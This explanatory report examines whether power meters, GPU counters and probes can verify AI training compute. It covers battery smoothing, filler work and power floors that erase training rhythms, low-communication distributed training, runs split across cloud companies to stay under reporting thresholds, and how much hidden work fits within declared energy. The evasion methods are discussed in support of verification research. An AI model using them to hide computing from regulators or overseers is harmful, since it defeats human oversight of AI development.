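Zhang and Mustafa then tested it against six appliance-recognition programs, ranging from Hart's method of matching totals to recent neural networks. With an 8 kWh battery, the average F1 score for four appliances in a British home fell from 0.77 to 0.16. In an American home it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. Both results come from a single day. On nine other days, some of them in other homes, the score fell by 32 to 94%.

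In the British home, the new design reduced F1 by 79%. Earlier learned controllers did nearly as well, with a reduction of 70% for one trained to flatten the load and 73% for one trained to minimise mutual information. Simple fixed rules reduced F1 by only 25%.

Battery size made a larger difference than the choice of learned controller. F1 fell by 33% with a 2 kWh battery, 42% with 4 kWh, 79% with 8 kWh and 83% with 12 kWh. Going from 8 to 12 kWh may have helped little because the controller could pass only 8 kWh a day through any of the batteries. When the limit was 2 kWh a day, the 8 kWh battery reduced F1 by only 24%.

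All six recognition programs were trained on traces from ordinary homes, none of them altered by the battery. Zhang and Mustafa list attackers who adapt to the controller as an important subject for future work. Work on GPU counters suggests that such adaptation could matter a great deal, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected every further run of a disguise once it had been trained on examples. An attacker who obtained the ten recordings might also search the trace for exact copies of them.

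He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion*, also try to mislead recognition programs. They use an adversarial attack, which is a change to a program's input chosen to cause mistakes, and their scheme keeps the electricity bill accurate. But Zhang and Mustafa point out that methods that alter only the reported readings don't protect against someone who taps the supply line. A battery changes the current in the line, so it affects both the reported readings and any measurements taken from the line.

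### Filling valleys and lowering peaks

A dummy load can only add to what the meter shows. To flatten the evening in the first example with a dummy load alone, the household would have to hold the meter at the evening's peak of 2.7 kW for all six hours, wasting 10.2 kWh to hide 6 kWh of real use. A 2.7 kWh battery could have produced a flat line at 1.0 kW by charging in the quiet hours and discharging in the busy ones.

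The water heater falls between the two. It can delay heating to avoid adding to a peak, but it can't turn hot water back into electricity to power the oven. Filler work on idle computers has the same limitation.

A low meter reading proves that a home with only a dummy load was using little power, because its real use can never be higher than the reading. If the home has a battery, a low reading may mean that the battery is supplying the rest of the power.

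## Power smoothing in AI data centres

AI data centres smooth their power use to protect power stations and the grid, using equipment similar to the batteries that can hide what a home's residents are doing. When thousands of GPUs all pause their calculations at once to exchange results, a site's demand can fall by tens of megawatts and recover within a second. A verifier with a facility meter would look for this rhythm, so smoothing it can also remove the verifier's evidence.

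### How training swings strain generators

In a large power station, several turbine stages and a generator share one long steel shaft. When electricity demand changes suddenly, the shaft twists slightly. It twists back and forth most easily at certain natural frequencies, and demand that keeps swinging at one of them can build up the motion until the metal weakens or breaks. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger and several remedies. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, had access to recordings from a large training job.

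Turbine shafts resonate at about 7 Hz and above, but the grid also has slower natural frequencies. Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and whole regions can do so across long transmission lines at frequencies below 1 Hz. The power swings in the recorded training job were mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps both ranges. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) points out that any abrupt change also contains components from 5 to 55 Hz, so a drop that occurs only once a second can still disturb a shaft.

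The effect of a data centre's power swings also depends on the strength of the local grid. Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to reduce these swings, estimates that a generator can experience two to three times as much of the swing on a weak grid as on a strong one.

Choukse and colleagues illustrate the risk to the wider grid with an incident in Florida in January 2019, when an unstable generating unit set off an oscillation with a driving force of about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only when the unit went out of service. It caused no serious disruption, but a large training job could produce a stronger swing.

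### Events and limits in 2026

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued a Level 3 alert about computing loads on 4 May 2026. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the reasons included sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds".

Training did not necessarily cause those oscillations. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, mentions one oscillation at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas and another at a data centre served by Dominion, and attributes both to interactions between control systems. It treats the fluctuating power use of AI computing as a separate risk, because loads that cycle at 0.1 to 2 Hz could cause oscillations over a wide area.

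On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia with a combined load of 3.8 GW disconnected from the grid (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. Data centres often disconnect because their protective equipment reacts to a disturbance on the grid, and smoothing the power drawn by training would not prevent that. In November, NERC and PJM each sent the federal energy regulator a proposal on computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

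Some grid companies already limit fast swings. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) lists several of these limits:

| Grid company | Largest permitted swing |
|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (ATC) and Southwest Power Pool | 25 MW within 5 seconds |
| Southern Company | 10 MW within 4–6 seconds |
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator (proposed) | 10 MW within 5 seconds |
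| Long Island Power Authority | 10 MW at 0.1–5 Hz, and 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz |

California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, has yet to choose its own limits on such swings.

The limits are in megawatts, so they are stricter for large sites. If demand at a 100 MW site falls by 30% in every training step, the operator has to remove two-thirds of the swing to meet a 10 MW limit. At a 1,000 MW site with the same pattern, the operator has to remove about 97%.

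### Filler work, power floors and storage

One remedy is to keep the GPUs busy while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity falls. It could raise the GPU's power to its rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5%.

The filler work produces nothing useful. The team considered running a second real job in the gaps instead, but saving and restoring that job each time would cause delays. Firefly also used many CPU cores because it had to process GPU readings every millisecond. A fault in the filler program could crash the training job, and a cloud company would need its customer's cooperation to run the two together. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another software method that also relies on a signal of GPU activity at millisecond intervals.

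NVIDIA's GB200 hardware can do something similar without extra software from the customer. The operator sets a power floor, the minimum the GPU should draw, and limits how fast power can rise or fall. In a test on real hardware, Choukse and colleagues set the floor at 65% of the GPU's rated power while a program switched repeatedly between high and low activity. They then simulated a 90% floor using the recorded training trace and found that it increased total energy use by 10.5%.

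The feature has a limited lifetime, which depends on how often the operator uses it and how much extra energy it burns. Even with the feature on, power can still vary by at least 20% of the rating, because the floor can't be higher than 90% of rated power and brief peaks can reach 110%. That is too much variation for a 100 MW job with a 10 MW limit.

The third remedy is to store energy while the chips wait and return it when they calculate. This avoids the waste and also lowers the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They recommend putting the storage in the racks, because storage further upstream would leave more of the site's electrical equipment exposed to the swings. Sharing one large store among many racks would bring little benefit, since the racks in a training run all pause together.

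They recommend combining storage with GPU controls, which can handle the larger changes when a job starts or stops. They also propose an emergency system that continuously checks the site's power readings for dangerous rhythms and slows or disconnects computers if it finds one. Such a system would also let the operator detect training steps, though a verifier would have no reason to trust its output.

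### Why the storage is small but expensive

Suppose a training job draws 100 MW while calculating and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds of every second. Its average power is 89.5 MW. To make the meter show a constant 89.5 MW, a store has to absorb 19.5 MW during each pause and supply 10.5 MW for the other 0.65 seconds. The energy it needs to hold is

D × q × (1 − q) × T

where D is the size of the drop, q is the share of each step spent at low power and T is the length of the step. Here that comes to 30 MW × 0.35 × 0.65 × 1 second, or about 6.8 megajoules (MJ). This equals 1.9 kWh, slightly less than the capacity of the 2 kWh home battery in the earlier example.

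However, the home battery would have to charge in about a third of a second, at nearly 20 MW. A large battery that takes two hours to charge at that power holds about 40 MWh, roughly 20,000 times the energy needed. Most of the cost therefore comes from equipment that can handle the power and from wear, since the store charges and discharges more than 31 million times a year. Kimpson and colleagues add that each cycle loses some energy.

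The three remedies would have different effects on this job, if the GPUs accounted for all of its power:

| Remedy | Meter shows | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–100 MW | 89.5 MW |
| Filler work up to the peak | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Power floor at 90 MW | 90–100 MW | 96.5 MW |
| Ideal storage | 89.5 MW | 89.5 MW, plus losses |

Filling the dips completely takes 252 MWh a day, which makes storage attractive despite the price of the equipment.

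Steps lasting 20 seconds would require 20 times as much storage as one-second steps, or 38 kWh, but no more charging power. If the job ended suddenly, the site's demand would have to take 200 seconds to fall from 100 MW to zero, because ATC limits changes of more than 50 MW to 0.5 MW per second. A store that absorbed this power would need a capacity of 2.8 MWh, nearly 1,500 times as much as for a one-second step. Such events are rare, so it is probably cheaper to let the GPUs burn the energy.

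### What operators can install now

NVIDIA combines these methods in its GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. When a job starts, the rack raises the GPUs' power limit gradually. If the job stops abruptly, a separate mode keeps the GPUs consuming power, then slowly reduces their consumption. Capacitors in the rack's power supplies absorb the faster swings during training. They take up about half the space in each supply and store 65 joules per GPU, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

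NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a language model. Peak grid demand fell by 30%, and the rapid fluctuations largely disappeared. The company says it will offer the same supplies for GB200 racks.

The capacitors might smooth power less effectively when training steps are slow. At 65 joules per GPU, a rack can store about 4.7 kilojoules (kJ). Jensen and colleagues cite a power draw of 120 kW for a GB200 rack. If a rack drawing that much power followed the pattern in the 100 MW example, evening out each one-second step would take 8.2 kJ of storage. The capacitors could remove at most 57% of the swing, or all of it if each step took half a second. The operator could use the GPUs' power floor to reduce any remaining swing.

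*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach that uses an active filter in the rack's power supply instead of energy storage for a whole campus.

There is less public evidence about batteries that serve whole sites. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) lists supercapacitors and Tesla's Megapack batteries among the possible remedies. Siemens Energy offers a unit that can absorb or supply 75 MW, and says in a sales presentation that it can reduce power swings between 0.1 and 2 Hz by up to 99%. That range includes every frequency that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches. Performance at a working data centre could be worse.

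The batteries in uninterruptible power supplies can typically supply power for only minutes and are not meant for constant smoothing. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes dedicated batteries as more suitable, but describes controlling them well as an open problem.

### What a flat trace means

A verifier who sees a flat power trace cannot conclude that the operator is hiding something. The grid company may require the smoothing, and the equipment may have come with the racks. GB300 racks have the same capacitors whether the operator bought them for training or only to serve models. The trace might also be flat because the operator is not training a model.

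Smoothing that only just meets the grid's limits may leave a detectable, regular swing in power. At the 1,000 MW site, a remaining swing of 10 MW is 1% of the load. Kimpson and colleagues assumed random errors of about 0.5% in each meter reading. A tracker that combines thousands of readings could probably find a regular swing twice that size, though cooling equipment or other jobs might still mask it.

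The tracker compares the size of power swings at different frequencies, so smoothing that shrinks them all by the same proportion leaves the rhythm visible until it is almost as small as the meter's errors. Smoothing concentrated near the step rate would hide the rhythm better.

A grid-friendly battery might work that way. *Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) proposes a system that tracks the grid's natural frequency and concentrates on power swings near it, because a small swing there can disturb the grid more than a larger one at another frequency. The rhythm of the training steps could disappear from the meter if it matched that frequency, but it might remain easy to detect at a different step rate.

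Filler work also causes a problem for verifiers who use a site's energy consumption to estimate how much computing it has done, because the energy used for filler would look like undeclared work. The operator would have to account for that energy, and could falsely claim that a hidden job was filler. In the 100 MW example, filler could make up more than a tenth of the site's consumption.

Grid companies may soon collect other information that would help. In its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC told planners to ask what each site is for, including the shares of training, inference and mining at sites with several uses. Grid companies face no penalty for ignoring the request, however, and the answers would ultimately come from the sites' operators.

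### Moving the meter

Kimpson and colleagues suggest two ways to recover a rhythm that storage has removed. In one, the verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still rises and falls with each training step. In the 100 MW example, this meter would show the original swing between 70 and 100 MW.

Alternatively, the verifier could measure the power going into and out of the store. The store has to charge and discharge in time with the training to flatten the load, so the readings would alternate between 19.5 MW of charging and 10.5 MW of discharging. They would show the full 30 MW swing without the steady part of the load.

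Both methods work from outside the computers if the store serves a whole facility or a row of racks. The verifier would need to inspect the wiring to check that no other store sits between the meter and the chips. Asking the operator to switch off smoothing for a test would be simpler, but at a large site this could break the grid company's limits.

Storage inside the racks is harder to deal with. In NVIDIA's design, the capacitors are part of the power supplies, so a meter on the storage would have to go inside them. A meter between the capacitors and the chips would have to go on the connections within the rack. If each rack drew 120 kW, a 100 MW site would have more than 800 racks. A verifier might check only a sample, but would then need to know that the operator could not move hidden training to the other racks.

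Neither method helps against filler work or a GPU power floor, because there is no energy store to measure and the chips themselves draw steadier power. A floor leaves some of the power swing, but filler work can remove nearly all of it. A fast current probe on the GPU's supply cable might still distinguish training from filler work, since the two use the chip differently. The experiments with such probes did not test this kind of smoothing.

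## Training spread across sites that rarely communicate

A facility's power meter can detect the rhythm of training because thousands of chips stop at the same moment to exchange results. Since 2023, developers have found ways to train language models with far fewer exchanges, which lets them combine chips at distant sites over ordinary internet connections. They mostly do this to use spare or cheaper hardware, or to keep a run going when chips fail, but it also changes what a power meter can detect.

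### Many steps alone, then one exchange

The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, typically several hundred. The groups then average their changes and update a shared model:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

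new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here θ denotes the parameters at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θₖ are the k groups' versions at the end. OuterOpt is the outer optimizer, which determines how far to move the shared model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four groups finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90. The average decrease is 0.10. An outer optimizer that only subtracted this decrease would set the parameter to 0.90, the average of the four versions. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. Every group then starts the next round from the new shared model.

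In the main test, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps and shared their changes to the model every 500 steps. At four bytes per parameter, one set of changes is 0.6 GB. Each group would have sent about 38 TB over the run if it had shared changes after every step, but its 128 exchanges came to only 77 GB. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained with the same amount of computing and an exchange at every step.

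DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes the waiting. Each group works at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. The team mainly wanted training to survive hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight independent groups kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single group. The method matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

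Other recent versions change how the groups share results. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the groups' copies of the model match only approximately, and in *SPICE* (2026) each group exchanges smaller parts of its model with more of the other groups.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a training run for a 72-billion-parameter model, the largest run of its kind when it was announced in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join, and at least 70 participants contributed. Participants compressed the changes they exchanged by a factor of more than 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB per exchange if the uncompressed changes used four bytes per parameter. In April, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) described plans for a much larger model on the same network.

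Other developers divide the model itself among participants, so that no participant needs enough memory for a whole copy. *Agora* (2026) describes training Pluralis-8B this way, mostly on consumer GPUs connected over the internet. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, applied the method to a 100-billion-parameter model, but stopped after about two days because the run was only meant to test feasibility.

The table estimates computing with the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each training token:

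| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Machines | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 17 groups on average, each with at least eight B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 nodes, joining and leaving over 40 days | 63% of a central H100 cluster |
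| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B count only the time lost to exchanges. Orion's 65% leaves out the periods when its three copies of the model synchronised, which took up another 18% of the time.

A run can also lose efficiency because the model improves less with each operation when the groups work apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that splitting a run among eight groups has the same effect as dividing its computing by 1.5. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a central cluster.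 With eight groups, Google's newer method did about as well as ordinary training, though a modest loss might not show up in benchmark averages.

These runs remain small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as Grok 4. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compared Covenant-72B to models from 2023 or 2024. Google has enough chips for larger runs, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it has used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

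### The rhythm at one site

The claims below are inferred from the timings of these runs and from power measurements of ordinary training, not from power traces of the runs themselves.

DiLoCo reduces communication between groups but not within them. In Google's system, each group works like a smaller ordinary training job, and its chips still pool their results at every step. If a group consists of thousands of chips at one site, the site's meter should still show power rising and falling about once a second. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed for facility meters should be able to detect this pattern if the group uses most of the site's power.

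The groups in Covenant-72B were much smaller and their steps much slower. They completed 30 steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds, because eight GPUs take a long time to process nearly 400,000 tokens with such a large model. INTELLECT-1's groups took about 23 seconds per step. Both rhythms are far too slow for the tracker, which looks for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but would then have to detect a very small part of a large data centre's load. The eight-H100 server at Brookhaven is rated at a maximum of 10.2 kW, about 0.1% of the load at a 10 MW data centre.

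Slow training steps also make short recordings from a current probe on a single GPU less useful. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relies mainly on the optimizer update. With one update every 40 seconds, most five-second recordings would contain none, so a verifier would need to record for longer.

### A slower rhythm that the groups share

Some of these runs also cycle much more slowly. In Covenant-72B, the groups computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes, so the cycle repeated about every 21 minutes. In INTELLECT-1, about 38 minutes of computing alternated with 8 minutes of exchange.

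Power should drop during the exchange, when the GPUs have little to calculate. A meter taking one reading a minute could show the drop. A meter averaging over 15 minutes would shrink a 70-second drop to at most 8% of its depth. The drop might still be visible if the group were the only large load on the meter.

Unlike the steps, these pauses happen at roughly the same time in every group, because all the groups have to finish a round before any can start the next. The total drop in power therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of groups. A verifier with meters at several sites could also look for drops that coincide, as evidence that the sites were working on the same job. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern continued for days, since unrelated jobs can pause at the same moment by chance.

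This method would not work on every run. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges pieces of the model while the chips keep calculating, and Decoupled DiLoCo never makes a group wait for the others. In Google's tests, each group sent and received one of 24 pieces at every step, so the exchange was almost continuous and left no long pause for a meter to detect.

### One hundred groups behind one meter

Suppose 100 equal groups of chips share a meter, perhaps at the supply to a large campus. In each one-second step, a group draws 1 MW while it calculates and 0.7 MW for about a third of a second while its chips exchange results with each other. If all the groups are synchronized, their 0.3 MW swings add up to 30 MW.

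If their timing is random, the typical combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of groups:

| Groups | Average load | Swing if the groups keep in step | Typical swing if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.3 MW |
| 10 | 9 MW | 3 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 100 | 90 MW | 30 MW | 3 MW |

With 100 groups, the swing falls from about a third of the average load to about 3%. That is larger than the 0.5% error per reading that Kimpson and colleagues assumed for their meter, so the meter might still detect it.

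Whether the tracker could recognise the swing as training depends on how much the step rates differ. If the groups used the same chips and did the same amount of work per step, their rates would be similar, and the 3 MW would be concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies and might stand out. If the rates were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, power fluctuations would increase across most of the search band. The tracker compares each frequency with the median of the band, so it might find nothing unusual. The trace would then look much like the irregular fluctuations the team used to simulate inference.

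Google's experiment with two generations of its own AI chips gives some idea of how much speed varies between groups. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, before the team added more variation to make the test harder. At around one step a second, an 18% spread covers about three of the 23 frequencies the tracker examines, so a broad peak might remain.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated one run that they call asynchronous, in which the step rate drifted widely and the timing shifted at random. Their three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. But a single run with irregular timing differs from many groups that each have a regular rhythm. The same classifiers also mistook look-alike loads for training, so even the 100% detection rate is weak evidence that a verifier could use them.

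A group can be as small as one GPU. On the single A100 the team measured, the 0.4% rhythm was about 1.5 W out of 370 W. If 10,000 such cards trained without synchronizing, their combined rhythm would typically be about 150 W out of 3.7 MW, or 0.004%. A facility meter would almost certainly miss it, but a probe on one card might still detect the optimizer update.

Some of the GPUs that trained Pluralis-8B were probably in people's homes, where the only meter covers the whole household. It would record an extra load of perhaps a few hundred watts for days, but a small heater or a mining rig could equally cause that.

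### How much regulators could miss

Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the most capable models must be trained in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI examined whether training over the internet could undermine that assumption. It concluded that training runs as large as those of leading companies are probably technically feasible this way, but that independent networks are unlikely to gather enough chips for them this decade.

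The computing used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap in computing would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. It compared the networks used for these runs with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the Bitcoin network, and estimated that they could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It still expects them to make regulation less effective, because rules that authorities can enforce only at large data centres won't cover models trained elsewhere.

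This forecast is about small companies and volunteers who pool their machines. Large technology companies are also preparing to spread training across several sites, but those sites can each draw a gigawatt and are connected by dedicated fibre-optic cables. A government could easily find these sites and meter each one.

### Splitting a run among cloud companies

A developer could also rent the groups from different cloud companies. Suppose a law requires reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If a developer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four companies, each sees only 5 × 10²⁵, too few to require a report.

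Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses GPU counters, might let each company recognise its part of a run as training, because every group of GPUs still carries out the usual forward pass, backward pass and update. The basic group in Covenant-72B was eight GPUs in one server, which was also the largest size Rahman and Tajdari tested. But they did not test low-communication training, and they analysed 30-second stretches, which are shorter than one of Covenant-72B's steps.

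Even a perfect classifier at each company would not be enough to identify a training run split among several companies. Many customers train models for ordinary reasons, and the classifiers would not show which customers were training the same model. Investigators would have to collect the companies' records, work out which accounts belonged together and add up their computing. Pauses that coincided across companies could help, but only if the training method had pauses. Otherwise, they would probably have to rely on payment records, network traffic or customers' identities.

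Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the total computing it needs, and may increase it. A regulator that received usage figures from every company could therefore still notice that a group of linked customers had together used enough computing for a very large run. It would miss any part of the run done on machines outside the reporting system.

Some of the work in a distributed training run is inference when viewed from a single site. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, which involved a 32-billion-parameter model and more than 800 nodes. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. A meter or classifier at a site generating answers would correctly report inference,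 even though the answers were used for training elsewhere.

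## What a power trace leaves undetermined

A power trace is better evidence of how hard a site's machines are working than of how many operations they perform or what those operations are for. It puts only a loose limit on the number of operations, and it gives little evidence about their purpose beyond the broad type of work. In the reinforcement learning example, an analyst could correctly identify inference from the power trace and still not know what the answers were for.

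### How hard the machines are working

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100 drew 63 to 96 W, depending on how recently it had been busy. The chip can draw about 400 W at full load, so a verifier could easily check a rule that certain chips stay idle.

Power is a less reliable guide to how fast a busy chip is working. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports how much power an A100 drew while repeatedly multiplying two large matrices. The chip drew about 239 W when every number within a matrix was the same. With random numbers, it drew about 398 W, or 67% more, and ran 4% slower. At 239 W it was already running at nearly its top speed for that kind of arithmetic, though an observer might guess from the power reading that 40% of its capacity was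 unused.

A circuit uses most of its energy when its inputs change. If a multiplier receives the same number twice in a row, few of its transistors switch. Power use therefore depends on how the numbers are arranged as well as on their values. Multiplying matrices that were half zeros took as much power as multiplying fully random ones if the zeros were spread evenly among the other numbers, because the inputs still kept changing.

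Random numbers raised power by only 19% on an ordinary server processor. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites experiments on several NVIDIA GPUs in which the choice of numbers changed power by nearly 40%. In *ZYFA* (2026), an AMD MI355X GPU lowered its own clock speed from 2.34 GHz to about 1.9 GHz when its inputs changed more from one instruction to the next.

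Bhalachandra and colleagues point out that a program might start with matrices full of zeros and gradually fill them with varied numbers. Its power use would then rise during the run, even though it was doing the same calculation at nearly the same speed.

### The energy cost of one operation

Rules on AI often set limits in operations. A US executive order, for example, temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ of them. To check such a limit with a power meter, a verifier has to convert energy into operations. Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a chip as

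P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the overhead, which covers leakage, cooling and everything else that draws power without calculating. A verifier who knew r and P₀ could work out F from the meter. But the operator controls both, and the meter measures neither separately.

A chip that completes N operations per tick of its clock performs N × f a second. Dividing its switching power, A × C × V² × f, by that number gives

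r = A × C × V² / N

The clock frequency f cancels out, leaving the switching share A, the capacitance C and the voltage V. The clock still matters indirectly, because a faster one usually needs a higher voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured how far r could vary on an A100 by running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use:

| What varies | Highest cost divided by lowest |
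|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

**Number format** is the number of bits the chip uses for each value. Wider numbers need larger circuits, and the chip completes fewer operations on them per tick. The combination that used the most energy, in 32-bit format, took 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation. The one that used the least, in 8-bit format, took 0.786 pJ. With 100 joules, the chip could therefore perform about 5 trillion operations of the first kind or 127 trillion of the second.

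A verifier can't assume that narrower number formats save energy. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a large language model on eight H100s used up to 56% more energy in 8-bit than in 16-bit format when it served only 8 to 16 requests at once, partly because of extra processing steps. The same task can also use different amounts of energy in different formats. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to imitate 32-bit multiplication with 16-bit circuits on an NVIDIA GB200. For large matrices, this method drew more power than the ordinary one but finished in less than half the time, and did about 40% more calculation per joule.

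**Memory use** made little difference in the A100 test, but it can account for most of the energy used in other work. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) puts a 16-bit operation on an H100 at 0.52 pJ and the transfer of one bit from the chip's main memory at 11.68 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 187 pJ, as much energy as 360 operations. When a chip multiplies large matrices, it uses each number thousands of times, so fetching adds little to the total energy. In decode for a single user, the chip fetches each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, so nearly all the energy goes into moving data.

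Voltage is missing from the measurements because the computing centre did not let the team control the clock. The estimate of 1.5 assumes that the voltage can move about 10% either way. The power level may also show little about speed. *Chopper* (2025) compares two versions of a common method for dividing training among GPUs, one of which ran the GPUs at a clock frequency about 25% higher than the other with no change in power.

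The variation is also large in realistic jobs. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6 between language-model runs that took about the same time on A100s. They estimated that a 16-bit operation uses about 18 times as much energy on the chip's general-purpose units as on its matrix units.

Their work also shows that hardware can perform more operations than a model requires, with up to 64 times as many matrix operations in decode with very few requests. This happens because a GPU multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size and fills any unused part of a block with zeros. Energy use reflects all the operations the hardware performs, including those on the zeros, while legal limits on training usually concern only the operations the model requires. A verifier who could count hardware operations perfectly would still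 have to estimate how many of them the model required.

### How much work can hide in the same energy

Suppose an operator declares 100 trillion 16-bit operations in one second. Kimpson and colleagues found that each of these operations uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ on an A100, depending mainly on the data. An honest run could therefore use as much as 219 joules on top of the overhead. If the declared work uses only 110 joules, the operator has 109 joules left for hidden work. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 pJ each, so 109 joules is enough for about 214 trillion of them. Both runs use 219 joules on top of the overhead, so the verifier has no grounds for an alarm.

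A more detailed trace doesn't necessarily help, because the operator could in theory match the power at every moment as well as the total. Many combinations of work, energy cost and overhead could produce the same trace. Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for the largest amount of hidden work that any of these combinations would allow.

The analysis assumes, in the verifier's favour, that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the operator performs the declared work in the declared format. Confirming the second assumption requires a method other than power measurement, such as re-running a sample of the jobs.

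Energy sets one limit on the hidden work. Let D be the number of declared operations. The verifier raises an alarm only if the site uses more energy than an honest run could. The operator gains most if the declared work and the overhead cost as little as possible, because the verifier has to allow for the highest cost of each. The hidden operations H then satisfy

H ≤ [D × (2.19 − 1.10) + uncertain overhead energy] / 0.51

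with energies in picojoules. The overhead is uncertain because the idle chip drew anything from 62.9 W to 96.2 W. After allowing for a 5% error in the readings, the team used a range of 59.8 to 101.0 W, which leaves 41.2 W in doubt.

It is easier to compare machines if both amounts are shares of capacity, meaning the most operations the chip could perform in the declared format. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If h is the share of this capacity that the declared work uses, the energy limit becomes

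hidden share ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

The units cancel in the last fraction, since a picojoule times a trillion operations a second is one watt.

Time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h remains. An A100 performs 8-bit operations at up to 624 trillion a second, twice its 16-bit rate, so

hidden share ≤ 2 × (1 − h)

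More declared work gives the operator more energy to hide behind but less time in which to use it:

| Share of capacity declared | Energy limit | Time limit | Most hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
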